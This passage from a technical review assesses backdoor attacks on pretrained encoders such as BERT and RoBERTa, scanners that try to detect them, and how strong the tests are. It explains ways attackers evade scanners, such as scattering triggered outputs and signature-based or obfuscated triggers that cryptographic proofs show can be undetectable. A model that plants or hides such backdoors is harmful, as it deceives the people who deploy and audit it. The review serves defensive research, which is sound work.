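Chen and colleagues tested the method on more than ten attacks, including patches, optimised triggers and frequency-based triggers, and reported substantial improvements over earlier defences. An attacker who knows which public encoders serve as references could look for a trigger that misleads those encoders too. A buyer who already has two or three trusted encoders could build the system on one of them, so the defence makes sense mainly if the suspicious encoder does something the others can't.

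### What carries over to text

Spreading out the cluster of triggered inputs weakens the attack, and this trade-off looks similar in vision and language. But DRUPE suggests that LMSanitator's adaptive tests may understate the threat from attackers who know the task. For example, an attacker who only wants to defeat a spam filter could use the encoder's normal vectors for legitimate mail as the target and spread the triggered messages among them. POR can't do this because its target is an arbitrary vector of plus and minus ones.

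INACTIVE has no exact counterpart in text. An attacker can slightly change every pixel of a photograph without anyone noticing, but has to change a sentence by whole words. The closest equivalents to INACTIVE's triggers are sentence structures and styles, so SynGhost might keep its cluster intact and still escape LMSanitator, for the same reason that INACTIVE escapes DECREE.

DECREE can't handle text triggers because words are discrete, and DeDe and DEFUSE would also be hard to transfer to text. DEFUSE could start from an image generator that already turned vectors into plausible pictures, but there's no equally ready tool for turning BERT's CLS vector into a sentence. The vector may not even contain enough information to reconstruct the sentence, because a clean BERT gives even unrelated sentences fairly similar vectors. A program that compared the rebuilt sentence with the original would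 also have to be very sensitive to small differences, since "The film was good" and "The film was not good" differ by only one word but should get opposite labels from a review classifier.

Comparing encoders avoids these problems. A developer could run each review through the suspect encoder and two trusted language encoders, and check whether the vectors agree. The trigger could be a word, a structure or a style, as long as the trusted encoders ignored it. Chen and colleagues describe their method as independent of data type, but they tested it only on encoders' representations of images and leave other types for future work.

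## How strong are the tests behind claims of robustness?

When LMSanitator or Patronus tests its own scanner against an adaptive attack, a low success rate could mean that the scanner is robust or that the attack was weak. Weak attacks turned out to be very common in a related field.

### Thirteen defences that failed better tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly so that an ordinary classifier mislabels them. All thirteen came from leading machine-learning conferences, and nearly all the designers had already run adaptive tests. Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence with existing attack tools. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

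One of these defences initially looked sound even to the attackers. It combined a classifier with a separate detector for each class, and it rejected an input if the detector for the predicted class gave a low score. The designers' own attack fooled the classifier and then raised the detector scores for wrong classes in general, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. An attack on that detector alone reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

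Another team had tested its defence with an attack that combined four goals in one loss without balancing them. Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a simple search between the original picture and a confidently misclassified version of it. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 to 0%, and the defence flagged none of the altered pictures. A third defence masked random parts of each picture, and averaging the attack over 40 such masks reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

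Their advice follows from such cases. An attack should target the whole defence, including its randomness, or a part whose failure would defeat it. It should optimise a good measure of success. Testers should try several methods and settings, keep the attack simple and, if it fails, find out why before they credit the defence.

### What carries over to backdoors

Testing a backdoor takes much longer than testing an adversarial example, because the attacker has to change the model rather than one input. An attacker can make hundreds of small adjustments to a picture and check the result immediately, but needs about half an hour to train and scan one backdoored RoBERTa-base. The scan is also a long optimisation, so it's hard to calculate how a change in the weights would affect the verdict. Published attacks on scanners are therefore more likely to be poorly tuned, and their failures are weaker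 evidence that a scanner is robust.

The attacker's limits are also less clear. Tramèr and colleagues allowed only alterations up to a fixed size, which gives "robust" a definite meaning. Backdoors have no agreed limit of this kind. A precise claim about a scanner would have to name a success rate s that makes the attack worthwhile, a loss of accuracy a that a developer wouldn't notice, and a detection rate d, and then state that for every backdoor

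$$\text{success}\ge s\;\text{ and }\;\text{accuracy loss}\le a\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;\text{detection rate}\ge d$$

One counterexample refutes a claim of robustness. Failed attacks support the claim only to the extent that the attackers tried hard. Wei and colleagues report success and detection side by side for two of their attacks, but they didn't set values for s, a and d in advance.

Most of the advice still applies, and newer guidance on backdoors agrees with it. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They recommend always testing against an adaptive attacker, and also against simple attacks, because some defences fail even those. They also ask for results on clean models, repeated runs and equal tuning effort for every defence compared.

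By their count, about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This doesn't fit the claim in their introduction that researchers almost never run such tests. They are right that having an adaptive test isn't enough, but their own experiments don't help much on this point, because they ran the same five existing attacks against every defence instead of designing new ones.

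A survey of image backdoors, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), also concludes that many defences have not been tested enough against adaptive attacks. It recommends testing each defence against attacks designed for it, such as those whose triggers vary from image to image.

### How the designers' tests compare

| | LMSanitator | DECREE | Patronus |
|---|---|---|---|
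| Adaptive attacks by the designers | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Encoders attacked | Four for two attacks, RoBERTa-base for the other two | One type of image encoder | BERT-base |
| Backdoored models per setting | 30 | 10 | Apparently 2 |
| Results reported | Detection for all four attacks, success for two | Success and average patch size | Trigger recall for one attack |
| Clean models in the main test | 480 | 111 | None |

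Wei and colleagues aimed each attack at one component of LMSanitator. They planted fewer target vectors to make the search harder, scattered the outputs to counter the entropy limit, and used common trigger words and the Wasserstein penalty against the distance loss. They never combined these attacks, though an informed attacker has no reason to use only one.

The choice of encoder also favoured the scanner, because the designers tried both penalties only on RoBERTa-base, where LMSanitator had missed no ordinary backdoors. A more demanding test would scatter the outputs of a RoBERTa-large backdoor with one target vector. The attacker might still gain little, since scattering makes the backdoor less reliable on any encoder.

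The scattering penalty is also a rather poor measure of what the attacker needs. It keeps rewarding scatter after the outputs are scattered enough to pass the entropy limit. It is computed only on texts with the attacker's own trigger, while LMSanitator checks whatever embeddings its search finds. Some of the attack success that the attacker gave up may therefore not have helped avoid detection.

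This test does pass one useful check, though. The backdoor works almost perfectly with the weakest penalty, and LMSanitator detects nothing with the strongest. We can therefore be fairly sure that the attack works as intended and that the interesting penalties lie between these two.

The same reasoning raises a doubt about the two attacks on Patronus that rarely succeeded. With a penalty close to zero, each is an ordinary backdoor, which works well. If an attack failed at every penalty strength Zhao and colleagues tried, even their weakest penalty was probably too strong. Zhao and colleagues also used only single-token triggers, which Patronus finds more reliably than whole words.

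Both teams also left out backdoors that hadn't trained properly. Wei and colleagues collected 30 good models, discarding any whose losses hadn't fully converged, and Zhao and colleagues excluded four failures. That's reasonable for measuring how often a scanner catches a fully working backdoor. However, a half-trained backdoor may resemble the partial collapse that an informed attacker aims for, so the discarded models could have been informative.

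### How much 30 models can show

Suppose a scanner detects 30 out of 30 backdoored models. Its true detection rate p could still be below 100%, because a slightly unreliable scanner can get lucky 30 times in a row. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{30}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.025^{1/30}\approx 0.88$$

The same method gives intervals for other results from the tests of LMSanitator.

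| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 backdoored models flagged | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 15 of 30 backdoored models flagged | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| 1 of 30 backdoored models flagged | 3% | 0.1% to 17% |
| 0 of 30 backdoored models flagged | 0% | 0% to 12% |
| 9 of 60 clean models flagged | 15% | 7% to 27% |
| 0 of 60 clean models flagged | 0% | 0% to 6% |

The uncertainty is greatest in the middle, where the attacker's best compromise seems to lie. At the third level of the POR scattering test, undetected success is 39%, but sampling error in the detection rate alone makes anything from 24% to 54% plausible.

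Larger tests are feasible. To be equally confident that the detection rate is at least 99%, a team would need to scan about 370 backdoored models without missing any. Training and scanning that many RoBERTa-base models would take roughly eight days on one consumer graphics card.

Patronus made 435 detections out of 436 in its main test, which implies a true detection rate of about 99% or higher for ordinary backdoors. Its adaptive test was much smaller. The reported percentages suggest it used two encoders in each of ten settings. If so, flagging both encoders in a setting would still be compatible with a true rate as low as 16%. Flagging all twenty would raise that minimum to 83%.

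Repeated runs matter for attack success too. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same simple attack. Accuracy on clean pictures was stable for most defences, but attack success varied a lot for more than half of them. Wei and colleagues averaged three trials. In their tests on restaurant reviews, the POR backdoor succeeded 23.6% of the time despite LMSanitator's check, with a reported spread of 11.6 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 52%.

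These intervals account only for random variation. They assume that future backdoors will come from the same process as the tested ones, but an informed attacker changes that process. Once a test has a few dozen models per attack, adding a new kind of attack is usually more informative than adding another hundred models with the old one. Abad and colleagues similarly recommend diversity over quantity.

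### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

When Wei and colleagues ran LMSanitator on the CLS vector, it wrongly flagged 9 of 60 clean RoBERTa-base models, or 15%. How much a flag means then depends on how common backdoors are. If π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

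If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner catches every one, then with f = 0.15 it flags about 151 models out of 1,000, of which only one (0.7%) has a backdoor. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models on public hubs, but even if it were one in 100, only about 6% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

Scanning all three output positions raises the overall false positive rate. For RoBERTa-base, the rate was 15% for the CLS vector, 10% for the MASK vector and 3% for the ordinary tokens. If the errors are independent, checking all three would flag about 26% of clean models.

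For BERT-base, LMSanitator flagged none of the 60 clean models in the CLS test, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, that rate would produce about 60 false alarms for every real backdoor. For at least half the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the false positive rate would have to be 0.1% or lower. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,700 clean models without a false alarm.

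The 60 clean models are also less varied than 60 independently trained models would be. For each architecture, Wei and colleagues made 120 clean models by fine-tuning the same download on six datasets with twenty random seeds each, then drew 30 at random for each attack. If they drew the POR and NeuBA samples separately, seven or eight models were probably in both. The results therefore apply to fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, and much less to a clean encoder that a hospital or law firm has trained from scratch. A scan would be most useful for that kind of encoder, because the buyer has no trusted original to compare it with.

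A clean result can also mislead. If attackers scan their models privately and publish only those that pass, every backdoored model they publish will pass, while 15% of clean models will fail. In the example above, a pass would then slightly raise the chance that a model has a backdoor, from one in 1,000 to one in 850. This again assumes that the two scans agree.

### Thresholds tuned on the defender's own backdoors

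Every threshold is a compromise between missed backdoors and false alarms. Wei and colleagues tuned LMSanitator's thresholds on five BToP models per architecture. Since these models are all backdoored, the tuning can show how lenient the thresholds must be to catch a backdoor, but not how many clean models they would flag.

Tuning on one attack may also favour that attack in the test. LMSanitator missed 1 of 120 BToP models, 2 of 120 models with the usual version of POR, 18 of 120 NeuBA models and 19 of 120 models with the version of POR that targets ordinary tokens. The higher miss rates for the last two may reflect tuning, but the researchers didn't tune on the usual version of POR either, so those two attacks may simply be harder to detect.

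Wei and colleagues checked one of their choices, the balance between the distance loss and the diversity loss, by varying it and measuring errors on 60 clean and 30 POR models per architecture. Equal weights gave the fewest missed backdoors on all four encoders, though not always the fewest false positives. The distance limit seems less settled. For RoBERTa-base, they used a limit five times as strict in the detection test as in the long search for target vectors. They explain that the long search is meant to find as many vectors as possible, but a buyer who copies the wrong settings could get a different verdict.

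Thresholds that suit one setting often fail in another. Abad and colleagues ran about 15 defences for image classifiers with their default settings on three collections of pictures. To measure how much a defence's results depend on the collection, they averaged the deviations in attack success:

$$\mathrm{MADS}=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\big|\mathrm{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\big|$$

ASR is the attack success rate in experiment e on collection i, μ_e is its average over the collections, E is the number of experiments and |D| is the number of collections. For most defences, the attack success rate varied widely across collections, and only three scored close to zero. Two of these three made the classifier almost useless on ImageNet, the largest collection, and the third couldn't handle ImageNet at all. A low score therefore shows that a defence is consistent, but not that it is good.

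Abad and colleagues acknowledge that testing a defence with its default settings may also underestimate it. But a buyer who has only a suspicious encoder can't tune the scanner on known backdoors in that encoder. The best substitute is to backdoor a similar clean encoder in several ways, tune the scanner on some of the attacks and test it on the others.

### Replication and shared benchmarks

Independent tests of the text scanners are scarce. Zhao and colleagues reran LMSanitator, but they had a competing method and had rebuilt LMSanitator to search for words. Nobody outside the original teams seems to have published an adaptive attack on either text scanner. DECREE has had more outside scrutiny. DeDe and INACTIVE both report attacks that got past it.

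Shared benchmarks mostly test image classifiers. BackdoorBench, a common test suite, covers 12 defences under a narrow range of assumptions about the attacker, according to Abad and colleagues. Their study adds more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing, but it's also limited to images. For scanners, they used only ten backdoored models per setting, so even a perfect score would be compatible with a true detection rate of 69%. They propose a public list of baseline results so that new teams don't have to repeat this work.

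Tramèr and colleagues are wary of fixed sets of attacks because, they say, someone can build a defence that stops any given attack but is still easy to defeat in another way. AutoAttack, an automated attack suite, covered four of the thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely by hand. A public set of backdoored encoders would have the same weakness, since designers could tune their scanners to it. Testing on it would identify scanners that fail even against known backdoors, but a good score wouldn't show that a scanner can withstand an informed attacker.

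A public collection of clean encoders would stay useful longer than a collection of backdoored ones, because nobody designs clean encoders to defeat a scanner. It would need encoders with many architectures, languages and training sources, including some trained from scratch. Scanner designers could then measure false positives on models they hadn't made, and buyers could compare scanners at the same false positive rate.

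## Could any scanner hold against every informed attacker?

Failed attacks can't prove that a scanner will catch every informed attacker, but cryptographers have proved that, for certain classifiers, some backdoors escape every scanner anyone could practically run. None of the proofs below covers an encoder like BERT, and it's unclear how much that should reassure defenders.

### What "undetectable" means

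The first precise definition comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. It amounts to a guessing game. Someone flips a coin and gives the scanner either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the scanner has to say which it is. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, measure success in this game by the scanner's advantage, which also follows from the detection rate d and the false positive rate f:

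$$\mathrm{Adv}=\big|\,2\Pr[\text{correct}]-1\,\big|=|d-f|$$

A scanner's advantage is the fraction of backdoored models it flags minus the fraction of clean models it flags, so guessing gives an advantage of zero. LMSanitator flagged 91.7% of ordinary backdoored models and 6.0% of clean ones, an advantage of 0.86. A scanner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient scanner's advantage shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. Against such a backdoor, an efficient scanner that catches 90% of the backdoored models also flags about 90% of the clean ones.

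Undetectability can be defined against a scanner with query access, which can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or against one with full access, which also gets every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that undetectability under full access is strictly stronger, because anyone who has the weights can also run queries. LMSanitator, DECREE and Patronus all use the weights to calculate gradients, so a proof of undetectability under query access alone doesn't show that they would fail.

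### The proofs from 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that a scanner limited to queries cannot detect it. They assume only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use these functions to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the trigger is a valid signature, the classifier can recognise it without containing the secret key, so a scanner would have to forge a signature to find a trigger through queries.

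The proof also implies that trigger inversion would fail, because no efficient procedure, even with all the weights, can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. An auditor might still notice the signature check among the weights, since the construction isn't designed to hide it. The result only partly applies to LMSanitator because it searches among embeddings that needn't correspond to any real text.

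The full-access proofs cover only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which here means detecting a faint pattern in a few unknown coordinates of random data. In both cases, the attacker replaces the random weights with ones that only look random. Any efficient scanner that could tell the difference would also solve the hard problem. A client who checked the training program and the data, but not the source of the random numbers, would miss the tampering.

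One of these backdoors, the lattice-based construction, gives its owner no special power, even though the scanner can't detect it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the secret key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the attacker's own.

### Closer to the networks people use

Choudhary and colleagues extend full-access undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. On CIFAR-10, their backdoor succeeded at least 93.5% of the time in three types of network. Across all the tests, three existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more in some cases than in others.

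Their proof compares the backdoored model with the original plus random noise, because nobody knows what distribution the weights of clean pretrained models follow. They argue that a sound scanner has to pass the noisy version, since it gives the same answers as the original. But a buyer could use a scanner that rejects both versions. Honest publishers rarely add noise to a finished model, so this would cause few false alarms in practice. The proof doesn't rule out such a scanner, and a simple one would compare the file with a trusted original.

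The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and 8.5 points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy version gives the same answers as the original, a defender could often win the guessing game just by measuring accuracy. Either the noise also lowers accuracy in these experiments, or the networks are too small for the theorem to be very informative about them.

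*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also targets modern image classifiers, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe its evidence of robustness to defences as empirical.

The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues comes closest to encoders, because their networks can output vectors. It's also stronger in one respect, since even a scanner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the clean and backdoored weights apart. The owner of the secret can take any input x and find a very different input x′ with almost the same vector:

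$$\|F(x')-F(x)\|\le\delta_0$$

Without the secret, no efficient procedure can find any two inputs whose vectors are closer than a larger distance δ₁. The ratio δ₁/δ₀ measures the backdoor's strength and grows exponentially with how much the first layer compresses the input.

They tried this on a network that turns small pictures of clothing into vectors, and a linear classifier on top reached about 89% accuracy. The network's first layer compresses 784 pixel values into 256 numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem at that size would only limit a scanner's advantage to about 0.57 and wouldn't guarantee a strength above 1. In separate tests on a single layer, the secret gave outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pair that three search algorithms could find. Bogdanov and colleagues say their statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this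 strong, though efficient scanners may still be unable to detect them.

### Judging one input at a time

A defender may have an easier task if they can wait for a suspicious input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with another game. The attacker chooses an original classifier and then receives a randomly drawn input to serve as the trigger. The attacker next builds a backdoored classifier that labels the trigger differently but disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender gets either the original with a random input or the backdoored version with the trigger, and has to say which.

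If computing time doesn't matter, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It's the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of labels.

The defender wins by learning a new classifier from a small random sample labeled by the suspicious classifier, then using the new classifier to predict the label of the input in question. Because the sample is small, it probably contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspicious classifier's answer.

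With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the product is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the VC dimension rises to a million, the product is 1 and the formula guarantees the defender only even odds. Large neural networks can easily have VC dimensions in the millions, so the guarantee would need an extremely rare trigger.

It matters that the attacker chooses the original classifier before knowing the trigger. Otherwise, they could choose an original that treats the trigger as an exception and a "backdoored" version that treats some other random input as the exception instead. In both cases, the defender would get a classifier with one exception somewhere and an input that looks ordinary, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help them tell the two cases apart.

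Attackers who use NeuBA or POR choose their own trigger words and can do so before they train the encoder, so the positive result doesn't apply to them. It also treats the trigger as a single input, while a trigger word works in any number of texts.

Limits on computing time make the defender's position worse. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of classifiers. But if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program in a way that hides which of two equivalent programs it came from. Under these assumptions, an efficient defender given both the full classifier and the triggered input would do hardly better than guessing. Checking inputs at run time, as DeDe and DEFUSE do, therefore doesn't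 get around undetectability in general.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program. Obfuscation can also prevent detection in some neural networks and language models, even with full access to the model. Bogdanov and colleagues consider that approach far from practical, and even the clean models in the proof must contain obfuscated circuits.

Defending a small decision tree takes little computation if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a long series to single them out. The defender counts the questions and rejects any input that needed too many. Christiano and colleagues would like to defend other models in a similar way, by examining how a model reached its answer instead of learning a replacement. Nobody knows how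 to do this reliably for a network like BERT.

### Do the proofs reach encoders?

The table shows why none of the undetectability proofs covers BERT as people actually use it.

| Proof | Scanner's access | Models covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), signatures | Queries | Any classifier | A scanner with the weights may find the signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), random weights | Full | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | BERT has many layers, and training changes them all |
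| Choudhary and colleagues | Full | Image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | The backdoor sits in the layers after the encoder, which the developer builds |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Full | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Training changes BERT's first layer, and triggered inputs don't share a target vector |

Another, more general reason for hope is that a backdoor in an encoder has to survive the developer's training and work for tasks the attacker doesn't know. Both requirements may leave traces that a backdoor in a finished classifier wouldn't. This argument is not a proof, and parts of it are weak.

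Attackers rely on representation collapse because they don't know the task, but the collapse appears only when the encoder receives a trigger or something that works like one. The idea behind the signature proof doesn't seem to require the output to be a label, so it could presumably protect a target vector just as well. A scanner that can't find a trigger would then have no collapse to measure.

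A better argument is that the backdoor might not survive fine-tuning, since a signature check has to work exactly and small changes to the weights could break it. The 2022 paper partly answers this by proving that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and doesn't change at all under gradient descent, whatever the training goal. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor already have this property. However, weights that never change during fine-tuning are suspicious, and a developer could notice them after a single training step. The survival argument is weakest for prompt-tuning, which disturbs the backdoor much less.

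A signature is also long and has to arrive intact. It fits easily in a photograph, but a one-sentence film review has very little room for it. This limit may protect text encoders better than any of their mathematical properties. Still, Wei and colleagues measured the trade-off between stealth and success only for the attacks they tried, and there is no proof that a better attack must face the same trade-off.

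### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) respond to undetectable backdoors by trying to remove them without first detecting them. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and have it add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of u almost certainly gives the correct sum, without the user having to find out which inputs cause errors.

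The same idea works for a model whose correct labels follow a nearly linear rule. To label a suspicious input x*, the defender asks the model about two random inputs on a straight line through x*. If these lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from x* and get the labels y₁ and y₂, extending the line back to x* gives

$$y^*=\frac{r_2\,y_1-r_1\,y_2}{r_2-r_1}$$

The defender repeats this and takes the median. Each random input, on its own, looks like an ordinary draw from the data, where the model is usually accurate, so an attacker gains little by corrupting x* and everything near it. Such corruption defeats randomized smoothing, an older defence that averages a model's answers around the input.

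The correction needs no new labelled data, but it magnifies errors. In the basic version, the guaranteed error is the model's usual error multiplied by 20 times the number of input dimensions, or by about 15,000 for 768 dimensions. A second version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a method for polynomial rules and another that produces a whole clean model if the labels depend mainly on a few strong patterns in the input, as in a shallow decision tree.

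All these guarantees need a model that is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The only security assumption is about the true labels, which the attacker doesn't control. The attacker may choose the input, which is much more realistic for a spam sender than the random trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game.

A suitable rule is hard to find for encoders. Whether a film review is positive isn't a linear function of its words, as "not good" shows. Classifier heads are often linear functions of the vectors that the encoder produces, but the attacker controls those vectors. Applying the method to those vectors would correct errors in the head, but the trigger would already have changed the vector. A developer could use a trusted encoder's vectors instead, but would then hardly need the suspicious encoder.
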